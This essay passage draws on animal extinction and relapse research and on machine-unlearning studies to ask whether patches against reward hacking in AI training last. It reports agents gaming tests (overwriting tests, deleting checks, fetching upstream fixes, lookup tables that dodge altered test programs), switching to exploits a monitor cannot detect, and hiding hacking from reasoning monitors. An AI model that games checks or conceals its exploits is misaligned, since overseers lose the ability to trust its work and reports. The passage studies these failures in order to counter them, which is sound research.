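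Psychologists disagree about why resurgence happens. Trask and colleagues treat the supply of rewards as a context. The rat learned to leave the first lever alone while food was arriving from the second, and when the food stops, that lesson no longer applies. According to a rival theory, based on behavioral momentum, food from the second lever disrupts the first response but also strengthens it, because it makes the whole situation more rewarding. When the food stops, the disruption ends but the added strength remains. Neither explanation requires the original learning to have disappeared.

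Outside the laboratory, several of these changes can happen together. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues tested spontaneous recovery and resurgence in combination, in 80 students playing a game about defending a coast from air attacks. For 12 trials, clicking one key shot down planes. For the next 24, that key did nothing and a second key worked. One group then waited 48 hours, another found that the second key no longer worked, a third experienced both changes, and a fourth experienced neither. The test had four trials of four seconds each.

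Students who experienced both changes clicked the old key 19.7 times a minute on average. The averages for the delay alone and the loss of reward alone add up to 21.6, which is not significantly different, so the researchers call the two effects additive. The comparison is rough, because adding the two groups together double-counts any clicking that would have happened anyway. The researchers also mention an experiment in which people returned to the training context and lost the alternative reward at the same time, and the old response exceeded the sum of the two separate effects. Deployment may change an agent's prompt, tools and task difficulty at once, so a test that varies only one of these could underestimate how much of an old behavior returns.

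An animal can benefit from retaining a response it no longer uses. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues describe this as a form of flexibility that helps with adaptation and problem solving. A lever or feeding place that has stopped providing food may start again, and an animal that had erased the response would have to relearn it from scratch.

### Fast and slow relearning

Rewarding an extinguished response again is the most direct way to bring it back, and animals often relearn it faster than they first learned it. Rats that have learned to press a lever over six half-hour sessions, and then had four more without food, relearn the habit significantly faster. Bouton describes the same effect in rabbits that learned to blink at a signal, in an experiment that ruled out spontaneous recovery or reinstatement as the full explanation.

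Bouton attributes this speed to the return of the training context, which is a more specific explanation than that the old learning was still there. During the original training, each reward came soon after other rewards, so recent rewards became part of the context in which the animal responds. Extinction takes place without them. When the experimenter starts rewarding the response again, the first few rewards recreate the training context, and the response renews. As evidence, Bouton reports that when rewarded and unrewarded trials are mixed irregularly during retraining, animals respond strongly after a rewarded trial and weakly after an unrewarded one.

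Animals that have been through many extinction trials sometimes relearn a fear or taste aversion more slowly than they first learned it, even when other evidence confirms that the original learning survived. According to Bouton, the context keeps bringing back what the animal learned during extinction, and relearning speeds up when the experimenter moves the animal to a different context.

Relearning speed is thus an unreliable measure of whether the original learning survives. The two-action agent relearned quickly without any hidden memory, and a rat can relearn a fear more slowly than it first learned it even though the original memory is intact.

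### What makes renewal stronger or weaker

More original training makes renewal stronger. Todd, Winterbauer and Bouton (2011), in *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization on the renewal*, gave one group of rats 12 sessions of lever-press training and another group 4, then gave both the same amount of extinction. Longer training strengthened ABC renewal and, in a further experiment, ABA renewal. ABC renewal was also stronger in rats that had learned to press in several different chambers. By analogy, an exploit that an agent has used for a long time in many environments should be more likely to come back than one that developers catch early in a single environment.

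Extinction in several contexts reduces renewal. Bouton describes an experiment in which rats learned a fear in one context and went through extinction in three others. The fear then returned less than usual in a fifth context, though it probably still returned somewhat. Extinction in three contexts worked less well when the rats had also learned the fear in three contexts. The outcome seems to depend on the balance between how widely the animal learned the response and how widely it learned to withhold it. Fixing one flawed training environment out of many would do little to shift that balance.

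Animals also show less renewal and less spontaneous recovery if a brief cue appears from time to time during extinction and again just before the test, as a reminder of extinction. Bouton cites a human example in which social drinkers repeatedly saw and smelled beer in a distinctive room without drinking it. Their salivation and urge to drink declined. In a different room, between 69% and 92% of the lost response came back, but less returned if the drinkers rated their urges with the same pencil and clipboard they had used in the first room. If agents behaved similarly, a developer could reduce relapse by carrying some feature of the repaired environment, such as a line in the prompt, into deployment. The original learning would still be there, and the protection would depend on the cue being present.

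It also helps if the conditions during extinction resemble those the animal will meet later. One method is to reward the response occasionally during extinction. Rats that received food on one in eight trials responded more during extinction than rats that received none, but they relearned the response more slowly afterward, because a reward no longer signaled that training had resumed.

Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, study a similar method for reducing resurgence. Rats alternate between sessions in which the alternative response is rewarded and sessions in which it is not, so they can learn to withhold the old response in both. Earlier research had found that this reduces resurgence when the two kinds of session are equally long. The equivalent for an agent would be training that includes tasks it can't solve honestly, with a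 penalty for the exploit.

### Renewal after punishment

A behavior stopped by a penalty, rather than by withholding the reward, can still return in a different setting. Bouton and Schepers (2014) showed this in rats in *Renewal after the punishment of free operant behavior*. The rats learned to press a lever for food in one chamber. In a second chamber, pressing still earned food but sometimes also brought a brief foot shock, and the rats stopped pressing completely. They pressed again when they returned to the first chamber, and they pressed more in a third, neutral chamber than in the second.

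The rats had learned which response to withhold in which place. Two results count against the explanation that the shocks simply made the second chamber frightening. Rats reduce their pressing far less when they receive the same shocks regardless of when they press. Bouton and Schepers also trained one response in chamber A and punished it in chamber B, and did the reverse with a second response. Each response returned in the chamber where the rats had learned it. Since the rats had been punished in both chambers, general fear of one chamber cannot explain the difference.

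In direct comparisons, rats show about as much ABA renewal after punishment as after extinction, and a similar amount of spontaneous recovery after eight days. But when pressing is rewarded again and the shocks are gone, rats that went through extinction relearn it faster than they first learned it, while punished rats relearn it at about the original speed.

*Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* describes a difference that likely explains this. Extinction takes the food away, while punishment leaves it available and adds a shock. A punished rat therefore learns to hold back while food is available, so the return of food does not take it out of the context where it learned to hold back.

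The comparison suggests that penalizing an exploit offers no more protection than leaving it unrewarded when the agent moves to a new context, but may offer more if the loophole reopens during training. The evidence for the second claim is weak. The relearning experiment used only 15 rats, and punishment had suppressed pressing more completely than extinction had, so the punished rats started retraining from a lower level. The two-action calculation shows how much a difference in starting level can matter.

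### Learning to withhold a response without making it

A patch that makes an exploit impossible also removes the agent's opportunity to try it and fail. Bouton, Trask and Carranza-Jasso (2016), in *Learning to inhibit the response during instrumental (operant) extinction*, examined how much this opportunity matters in rats. The rats learned to press a lever or pull a chain for food while a signal was on. Some then went through ordinary extinction, in which they could still respond during the signal but earned nothing. Others received the signal equally often without food, but had no lever or chain. Only ordinary extinction weakened the response to the signal.

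Extinction was also specific to the response, with no effect on a different response that the rats had learned to make during the same signal. But it did carry over to the same response under another signal, so an animal that learns to withhold a response in one situation can also withhold it in another. This is somewhat encouraging for developers who can't repair every environment, provided that the agent can still try the exploit and fail in the ones they do repair.

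Bouton's 2011 experiments on renewal support the same conclusion. Some rats spent an extra 16 sessions of 32 minutes, more than eight hours in total, in the training chamber with the lever withdrawn. When the lever was returned, they pressed it about as much as rats that had spent no extra time in the chamber. In the first two experiments, only two hours in the training chamber with an unrewarded lever greatly reduced pressing there.

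Responding repeatedly without reward does not guarantee a lasting change either. An early explanation of resurgence was that the second lever keeps the rat too busy to learn that the first no longer produces a reward. Trask and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause. Rats in one group pressed the unrewarded first lever an average of 597 times in a single session, which gave them many chances to learn this, yet they later showed strong resurgence. Bouton and colleagues also cite Pavlovian experiments in which the animals that responded most during extinction later showed more recovery.

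Deleting a project's later Git history creates both situations at once. The agent can still search for the fix but finds nothing, like a rat pressing a lever that no longer delivers a reward. It can't copy the missing fix, just as a rat can't press a lever that has been removed. The evidence from rats suggests that the agent could stop searching in the repaired folders but still copy a fix as readily as before when it finds one elsewhere.

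## The view that the old learning can be erased

Some theories of learning predict that extinction weakens the original learning and, if it goes on long enough, removes it. The best known is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, two decades before Rescorla found that rats still connected an extinguished response with the food it used to earn. *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) sums up the rule's prediction as "extinction is unlearning" and notes that researchers widely reject it. The rule is still useful here because it also predicts renewal when the animal's surroundings are included as a cue.

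### What unlearning predicts

The rule gives each cue a strength, which represents how much the animal expects the outcome when it meets that cue. After every trial, the strength of each cue that was present changes:

change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − summed strength of all the cues present)

The outcome is 1 if the food or shock arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The difference in parentheses is the prediction error, which measures how much the outcome surprised the animal.

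If a tone is the only cue, its strength rises toward 1 as long as food follows it. When the food stops, each trial removes a fixed fraction of the remaining strength. With a learning rate of 0.2, 20 trials reduce a strength of 1 to about 0.01. The animal keeps no separate record of the earlier learning, so that learning cannot return in another place or after a delay.

The tone always sounds in some place, and the animal can learn about that place too. Suppose the tone and the chamber are equally noticeable, so that their strengths change at the same rate. After training in chamber A, each has a strength of 0.5, for a total of 1. The experimenter then moves the animal to chamber B and stops the food. The tone and chamber B together predict 0.5, but no food arrives, so both strengths fall by equal amounts until they sum to zero.

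| | Tone | Chamber A | Chamber B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning in A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After extinction in B | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Adding the strengths gives a predicted response to the tone of 0 in B, 0.25 in a new chamber C, and 0.75 back in A. The rule predicts strong ABA renewal and weaker ABC renewal, as in Bouton's rats, even though extinction has halved the tone's strength. Renewal alone therefore does not show that the original learning is intact, because part of it may be gone while chamber B's negative strength suppresses the rest.

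If learning and extinction both take place in A, the strengths of the tone and of A fall to zero together, and the rule predicts no AAB renewal. This fits the studies that found none. It could also fit Bouton's 2011 experiments, which did find AAB renewal, because the free pellets beforehand would have given B some strength, and extinction in A would not have reduced that strength.

The tone corresponds to the common weight in the earlier calculation about repaired and unrepaired folders, and each chamber corresponds to a specific weight. If a repaired environment looks exactly like the original, training there changes the same weights that produced the exploit and can in principle unlearn it completely. Anything that marks the environment as repaired can absorb part of the correction. For example, if the animal learns about chamber B three times as fast as about the tone, B's strength falls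 to −0.375 and the tone keeps 0.375 of its original 0.5. Similarly, a conspicuous patch, such as one that adds a notice about the missing Git history to the prompt, would leave more of the exploit in place than one the agent can't see.

### Does the extinction context hold the response back?

A cue with negative strength is an inhibitor, and *Safety Learning in Anxiety, Pavlovian Conditioned Inhibition and COVID Concerns* describes two standard tests for one. In a summation test, the experimenter presents the suspected inhibitor together with another cue that the animal has learned to respond to. An inhibitor reduces the response. In a retardation test, the experimenter starts pairing the suspected inhibitor with the outcome, and the animal should learn the connection more slowly than it would for a neutral cue. If chamber B is an inhibitor, it should reduce the response to other signals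 for the same food, and rats should be slow to learn that B brings food.

Several of the lever-pressing experiments are evidence against an inhibitor this general. Extinguishing one response during a signal did not reduce a different response during the same signal. This is in effect a failed summation test, with the signal in place of the chamber. In Bouton and Schepers's study of punishment, each of two responses returned in the chamber where the rats had learned it, which a single strength for each chamber cannot explain. Extra time in A without food did not weaken renewal, although it should have removed A's own strength and cut the predicted response there from 0.75 to 0.25.

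*SSCC TD*, a paper on a computer model of conditioning, accepts that the context's own strength contributes to renewal, particularly when the animal returns to the training context, but it does not accept that this explains every case. Animals seem to learn something more specific than that a place is generally bad for food.

Animals may still lose part of the original learning during extinction. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* gives two reasons to think so. Fear usually returns only in part after extinction, and extinction changes the connections between neurons in a way that resembles a reversal of their earlier strengthening. The partial return is weak evidence, because an animal that remembers both the fear and the extinction perfectly might also respond less than before. The changes in the connections are more direct evidence, but they don't show how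 much of the memory is gone.

### How surprise could decide what is erased

The Rescorla-Wagner rule always revises the strengths of the cues that are present. Latent-cause theories add an earlier step, in which the animal works out what situation it is in. A latent cause is a hidden feature of the world that explains what the animal observes, such as an experimenter who is giving shocks after tones. In Gershman and colleagues' version, the animal keeps a separate set of strengths for each cause.

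On each trial the animal starts by assuming that a few causes explain most events and that a cause that was active a moment ago is probably still active. It then compares how well each known cause, and a possible new one, would have predicted what it has just observed. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the assumptions with this evidence and give each cause a probability. Finally, it revises each cause's strengths in proportion to that cause's probability, using nearly the same formula as Rescorla and Wagner's.

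With the settings in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022), three pairings of a tone with a shock raise the animal's expectation of a shock from 5% to 79%. If the next tone comes without a shock, that outcome had a 21% chance under the old cause and a 95% chance under a new cause, for which the expectation of a shock again starts at 5%. The missing shock therefore favors a new cause by about 4.6 to 1. After many such tones in a row, the animal concludes that a new, safe cause is at work. It learns that the tone is harmless under that cause and keeps its 79% expectation under the old cause.

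Fear can then return in the ways Bouton described. After a long delay, the dangerous cause is about as likely to be active as the safe one, so the animal is afraid again. An unexpected shock is also evidence that the dangerous cause is back. But if the change from shock to no shock is gradual enough, each step still fits the old cause fairly well, so the animal should revise its old expectation instead of forming a new one, and no separate fear memory should survive.

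### Gradual extinction

Gershman, Jones and colleagues tested this prediction in rats in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013). All the rats heard three tones that each ended in a foot shock. The next day they heard 24 more tones in the same box. One group received no more shocks, a second received five that became less frequent, and a third received five that became more frequent. No group received shocks during the last nine tones. The table shows the percentage of the tone that the rats spent frozen in fear, at the end of extinction and at a later test.

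| Extinction | Tones followed by a shock | 30-day delay: end of extinction, then test | Two shocks without a tone: end of extinction, then test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 24%, then 28% | 13%, then 54% |
| Gradual | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 | 30%, then 22% | 26%, then 32% |
| Reverse | 1, 6, 10, 13, 15 | 27%, then 34% | 23%, then 56% |

The schedules of the gradual and reverse groups differed only in the timing of one shock, which came on the third tone or the thirteenth. Yet after the two reminder shocks, the gradual group froze little more than half as much as the reverse group. The result after 30 days is less impressive, because the gradual group froze only six percentage points less than the standard group, which had recovered very little fear.

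In the 30-day experiment, however, the gradual and reverse groups were more afraid than the standard group one day after extinction. Gershman and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2021), which removed one rat that had no data for the 30-day test, adds that fear in both groups had risen since the end of extinction. The main result held after the correction. Gershman and colleagues argue that this extra fear should have made recovery at 30 days more likely, but fear would not be expected to rise overnight if the procedure had erased it.

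Song and colleagues report that the original latent-cause model, which inspired the experiment, could not reproduce the difference between the gradual and reverse groups. Their own version does, but it needs further assumptions, such as that between sessions rats settle on the single most probable account of what happened. They tuned its settings to match the results, and it predicts which group will freeze more but not how much. Part of the difficulty may be that each tone still ended in either a full shock or none, so the schedule made shocks rarer without making each surprise small.

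Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, made the surprises smaller by weakening the shock gradually. Their rats first learned to fear a tone that came with a 0.8-milliampere shock. Over the next three days, the gradual group received shocks of 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1 milliamperes with the tone, while the standard group heard the tone alone. Both groups then had further extinction without shocks. Two weeks later, the gradual group showed less spontaneous recovery of fear than the standard group (p = 0.043).

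Two further experiments suggest that the gradual decline in shock intensity matters, not just exposure to weak shocks. Rats that received the same weak shocks in a scrambled order showed as much reinstatement as rats with standard extinction, and rats that went straight from 0.8 to 0.1 milliamperes showed as much spontaneous recovery. However, most groups had only eight rats, and in each of the first four experiments the benefit was statistically significant in just one kind of test, sometimes spontaneous recovery and sometimes reinstatement.

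The benefit also depended on the rats having no other sign that the situation had changed. When Kennedy and colleagues trained the fear in one chamber and ran extinction in another, more fear returned after gradual extinction than after standard extinction. A three-week gap between training and extinction had the same effect. The version of the latent-cause model they tested predicted that neither change would matter. Other versions can explain the reversal because they let a change of place or time add to the surprise.

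Attempts to repeat gradual extinction in people have had mixed results. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, tested 31 people. Those who had gradual extinction startled less at the test. Shiban and colleagues report no difference between the groups during extinction, but Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of gradual extinction training*, point out that the groups already differed in startle at the end of extinction. Wang and colleagues also describe three experiments, with 339 people in all, that found no benefit.

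Wang and colleagues' own study is the most relevant to patches because it tested ABA renewal. Each of the 108 participants received one of the three schedules from the 2013 rat experiment, with mild electric shocks. The gradual and reverse groups kept reacting to the warning picture throughout extinction, perhaps because they noticed a pattern in the shocks. The study therefore could not show whether gradual extinction reduces renewal.

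A developer could imitate gradual extinction by lowering the reward for an exploit in steps. The comparison is imperfect because a rat feels the shock or its absence, whereas a language model in ordinary reinforcement learning does not receive its reward as input. The reward only determines how the weights change afterward. The agent can detect a patch only through visible signs, such as a missing folder or a blocked command. If any lesson carries over from the rat experiments, it is probably that the patched environment should look as much like the original as possible.

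### Recalling a memory before extinction

Retrieval-extinction is another attempt to direct extinction at the old memory. The experimenter presents the tone once without a shock, waits between ten minutes and an hour, and then runs ordinary extinction. In early studies of rats and people, this reduced the later return of fear. The result is puzzling because the reminder is itself an extinction trial. Gershman and colleagues propose that the reminder leads the animal to infer that the old cause is active again, so the trials that follow can revise the old memory. Many neuroscientists favor a biological account in which recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, so the brain has to store it again.

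The effect is in doubt. *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size* repeated the best-known human experiment with more than 60 people, enough for an 85% chance of detecting a halving of the fear memory. Fear came back equally for the cue with a reminder and the cue without one. The original study, with 18 people, did not report a direct comparison between those two cues. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 242 articles in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* and found their aims and methods too varied to pool the results in a meta-analysis.

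Some studies still report positive results, but the findings are inconsistent. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* reports that the procedure reduced people's fear within a short time, and it tested separate groups after 30 minutes, 6 hours and 24 hours. In *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction*, by contrast, rats that had received the reminder showed no sign of extinction about three hours later, while rats with ordinary extinction were much less afraid. *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear* did not find the expected effect in its first experiment with rats. In its second, the procedure reduced how much fear the rats relearned whether or not a shock followed the reminder, so surprise does not seem to have been necessary.

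Vaverková, Milton and Merlo (2020), in *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence*, explain why such failures rarely settle the question. The reminder has to surprise the animal enough to make the old memory unstable, but not so much that the animal stores a new one. The right amount depends on the memory's age and strength. In one experiment, three minutes back in a chamber was enough to make an ordinary fear of it unstable, but a strong fear took ten. So if a reminder has no effect, researchers can always conclude that they used the wrong conditions. Vaverková and colleagues warn that this could make the theory impossible to disprove until someone finds an independent sign in the brain that a memory has become unstable.

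### Copying behavior into a new network

Unlike animal trainers, developers of neural networks can train a second network to behave like the first without giving it the first one's weights. In this procedure, called distillation, the original network (the teacher) produces outputs for many inputs, and the new network (the student) learns to reproduce them. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, applied distillation to machine unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or data from a model.

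They began with a small language model trained on English and Korean text, and a comparison model trained only on English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the outputs were almost identical. They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the same outputs. Then they fine-tuned each model on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean quickly, while the network that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern in arithmetic models, with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

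This is close to the fair test proposed earlier, because the two students gave nearly identical outputs before retraining. A leftover probability therefore cannot explain why one relearned so much faster. The bilingual model's weights must have still contained something useful for Korean that no longer showed in its outputs.

Developers usually lack a model that never learned the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues also tried imperfect teachers. They applied three common unlearning methods to models and distilled each resulting model into a fresh network. The students relearned the unwanted material much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases about as slowly as a model trained without it. Students distilled from poorer teachers were less resistant to relearning. In arithmetic, the weakest method left its teacher with 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed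 to keep, compared with 80% for a better method.

A fresh student needs about as much training as the original model did. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged copy of the teacher instead:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. With a larger α, the student relearned the unwanted material more slowly, but the repair took more training. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute that retraining took.

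These results come from models with 100 million and 300 million weights. On Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and hacking knowledge but damaged the model's general knowledge. With α at 0.25, accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test fell from 55% to 49%. At 0.35 it fell to 37%, and at 0.6 to 25%, the level of guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, since they could use only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. They expect large developers to do better, which is plausible, but their experiments do not show it.

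If a developer distilled a patched agent in this way, the result would depend on the choice of tasks. Suppose the agent no longer copies fixes in repaired folders but still copies them in unrepaired ones. If the distillation tasks include unrepaired folders, the student will learn the exploit from its teacher, much as OpenAI's later models picked up goblins from the outputs of earlier ones. If the tasks include only repaired folders, the student gets no examples of the exploit, but also none of leaving an available fix alone. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by including Korean text in the distillation data, so their students could copy how the teacher handled it.

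### Moving the weights away from the original

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied the same problem in image classifiers, where complete removal is easier to define. They trained a network on 50,000 small images in ten classes and tried to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. A network retrained from scratch without those pictures recognized just under half of them. Several unlearning methods lowered the original network's accuracy on those pictures to about the same level.

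The team then fine-tuned the treated networks only on the images they were supposed to remember. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, while the accuracy of the network retrained from scratch did not change. Siddiqui and colleagues call this spontaneous recovery, which is a fairly good name because the old learning returned without any further training on the forgotten pictures.

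The best predictor of recovery was how far unlearning had moved the weights from their original values, measured by Euclidean distance. The methods that failed had hardly moved them. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed methods to increase the distance. One adds random noise to every weight and then retrains the network on the images it should keep. Another rewards distance during training. Both resisted recovery much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant methods had the lowest accuracy on new images.

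Later work has taken up the idea. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly mixes a model's weights with random ones. Enough rounds of this would make the weights statistically similar to those of an untrained network. Lee and colleagues' results are also consistent with the idea, because resistance in their language models depended mainly on how much of the old weights they discarded and hardly on the noise they added.

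But the distance the weights move cannot be the whole explanation. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing what the network computes or how quickly it relearns. Large changes help only if they disrupt whatever supports the unwanted behavior. A developer who doesn't know where that is has to damage the network broadly and then spend compute repairing it.

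Siddiqui and colleagues found that the network did not forget the airplanes when they only continued training it on the images it should keep. Adding weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights toward zero, worked better and made recovery less likely. Ordinary patching closely resembles the method without weight decay, because an agent that keeps training after a patch has made its exploit impossible no longer encounters a successful exploit.

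## The view that a patch redirects the agent to another exploit

The first two views disagree about whether a patch erases the old exploit or only suppresses it. On the third view, training can lead the agent to another exploit in either case, if the environment contains one. Developers usually keep rewarding the same test results or scores after a patch, and training still favors whatever earns more.

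The essay *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that a patch will predictably redirect the agent to another exploit under three conditions: the agent is searching for whatever meets some criterion, such as high reward; the domain is so rich that nobody can list every alternative to a banned action; and the developers have not fully specified what they want. A ban on playing the center square in tic-tac-toe leaves no substitute, because anyone can check that no other square serves the same purpose. But if an AI is supposed to make people happy, banning it from giving them heroin leaves other drugs that would probably have much the same effect. The essay compares this to people who respond to a ban on a profitable practice by adopting one that barely complies with the law.

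A related post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, argues that the replacement will often be as close as possible to the banned behavior, and perhaps just as dangerous. The banned behavior was probably valuable to the agent, so similar behaviors are likely to be valuable too.

### How training moves from one exploit to the next

The earlier two-action calculation extends to an agent with several possible actions, each with its own score:

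change in an action's score per step = learning rate × p × (the action's reward − average reward)

Here p is the probability of the action, and the average covers everything the agent currently does. Suppose two exploits each earn a reward of 1, and honest work earns 0.2 on average. The agent uses the first exploit 79% of the time and the second 1.6% of the time. Its average reward is 0.84, so the second exploit is only slightly better than average and the agent's use of it grows slowly. When a patch cuts the first exploit's reward to zero, the average drops to 0.05. The second exploit still earns 1, so its lead over the average is now six times as large.

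The table follows this agent after the patch. One unit of training is 1 divided by the learning rate.

| Units of training since the patch | First exploit | Second exploit | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 1.6% | 19% |
| 15 | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| 35 | 20% | 8% | 71% |
| 50 | 9% | 70% | 22% |

At first the patch appears to work, because honest work spreads faster than the second exploit. Both earn more than the new average, but the agent already does honest work far more often. Once honest work dominates, the average reward settles near 0.2. The second exploit still earns 1, so it keeps growing until it takes over. Developers who measured only the first exploit, or stopped measuring at 35 units, would conclude that the patch had worked.

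*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* describes a controlled experiment that trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on puzzles whose solution is a sum that uses each given number once and reaches a target number. The model returned both a solution and a function to test it, and earned full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by returning a test that accepted anything, by deleting the check that each number appears only once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The researchers' monitor could detect only the first method.

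Before reinforcement learning, the model used the detectable exploit in 2.0% of attempts and deleted the check in 1.6%. Without a countermeasure, it learned to use the detectable exploit in most attempts. With a penalty on that exploit, the model stopped using it but deleted the check in about 26% of attempts. The result was similar regardless of the penalty's size, and the monitor would have reported no hacking.

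In the runs that used the study's removable adapter, the monitor did not affect the reward, so training still rewarded the detectable exploit. The undetected exploits did not emerge in these runs. This fits the calculation, in which the agent gains little from a second exploit while the first still earns full reward. However, these runs also included extra training on problems with no loophole, which may have contributed to the result.

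The temporary honest phase in the table resembles the one that Wu and Tang observed before their models settled on overwriting the tests with print statements, although their experiment involved no patch. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. By the end, Phi-4-mini overwrote the tests in 99.9% of attempts and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. When the same models trained without access to the tests and received it only for the evaluation, the rates were 2.5% and 1.9%.

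The return to cheating also left the model worse at solving problems honestly. When Wu and Tang took away access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the version that never had access during training.

Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase taught the models more about what passes, which helped them find a better exploit. A simpler explanation, based on the calculation, is that the print-statement version only had to turn up occasionally and earn more than the average attempt. Their experiments do not show which explanation is right. Redirection is not inevitable, since Phi-4-mini stayed honest on the easier problems.

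### Patches that block only one route

Larger training runs show the same kind of shift, though with less experimental control. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments. They audited the model's attempts every one to three days and merged 305 patches during the run. One patch removed later commits from the Git history of a set of coding tasks. In an audit after that patch, the model had instead downloaded the project or the maintainers' fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

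With a difference that large, training would strongly favor the downloads. The team could not cut off the network, because setting up the tasks required it, so they built a filter that allows or blocks individual addresses and becomes stricter before the agent's first command. The filter had to account for projects in the programming language Go, because the public server that supplies ordinary Go packages would also supply any later version of the project the agent was supposed to repair.

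Another environment asked agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agents could see the test programs, so they could exploit the environment by storing the correct output for each one in a table. To catch this, the environment also tested the compilers on copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent got around the check by ignoring names and spacing when looking up answers. Its table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. Changes to the code itself, such as redundant parentheses, then made the table miss 98.6% of programs. Zarov and colleagues consider using new programs for every test to be the only complete fix. They recommend that developers "close the property, not the symptom", which here means making stored answers useless instead of blocking one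 way to look them up.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* studies patches to written rules. It uses SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. For the 32 systems based on real regulations, the researchers removed amendments that had closed known loopholes and checked whether a model would find those loopholes again. The other 40 systems contain planted loopholes, half of them in realistic institutions and half in fictional worlds.

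In each round, the model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes plans. A second model works out what each plan would achieve and scores it. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it to the next prompt. A plan that breaks an added rule gets no reward. In an example about airline tickets, the trained model proposed buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover. It also recommended taking only carry-on luggage and not linking a frequent-flyer account, which would make the trick harder for the airline to detect or punish.

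These patches are text shown to the model rather than repairs to code. Deleting Git history takes an answer away, but an added rule only forbids an exploit that worked, and it describes that exploit to the model. The reward also directly encouraged new strategies, because a plan earned a bonus if it beat the best score so far. Both features probably make redirection more likely than after an ordinary patch.

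The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found, for the same total number of plans.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted, realistic | Planted, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with patches | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Untrained model, no patches | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Untrained model with patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Training helped most on the real regulations, but the untrained model had already found more than half of the loopholes in them, and it may have known some of these from public reports. On the fictional systems, the untrained model did better than the trained one. Much of the "redirection" in SocioHack may therefore be the model trying ideas it had before training.

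The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the systems based on real regulations. The model kept finding loopholes, from 12 under the rules for basketball salaries to 65 under those for airline tickets. Many patches left the mechanism of an exploit in place but still had an effect. In four of the five systems, scores peaked early and then declined. In the last round, no plans passed in four systems, and 17% passed in the airline ticket system. The model was still producing variants of old exploits, but they mostly no longer earned rewards.

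A long series of patches can therefore make exploits less worthwhile even if it never eliminates them. In a small enough environment, it might eliminate them. Xiaomi's developers tried to do this by repeating their repairs until *MiMo-V2.6*'s hack agent found no more exploits.

### When the penalty changes what the agent reveals

A penalty can also leave the exploit in place and make the agent less open about using it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check this text for signs of hacking. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a second model reading this reasoning can detect hacking much better than one that sees only actions and outputs. They also warned that training could encourage models to conceal hacking.

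Google later saw this happen by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. This happened in a small run that did not contribute to any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

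During training, the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Someone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement, although hacking had probably increased.

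The 61% drop is in words, and the number of openly discussed hacks probably fell much less. If hacking rose by 26%, as the associated features did, openly discussed hacks fell by about a tenth and silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

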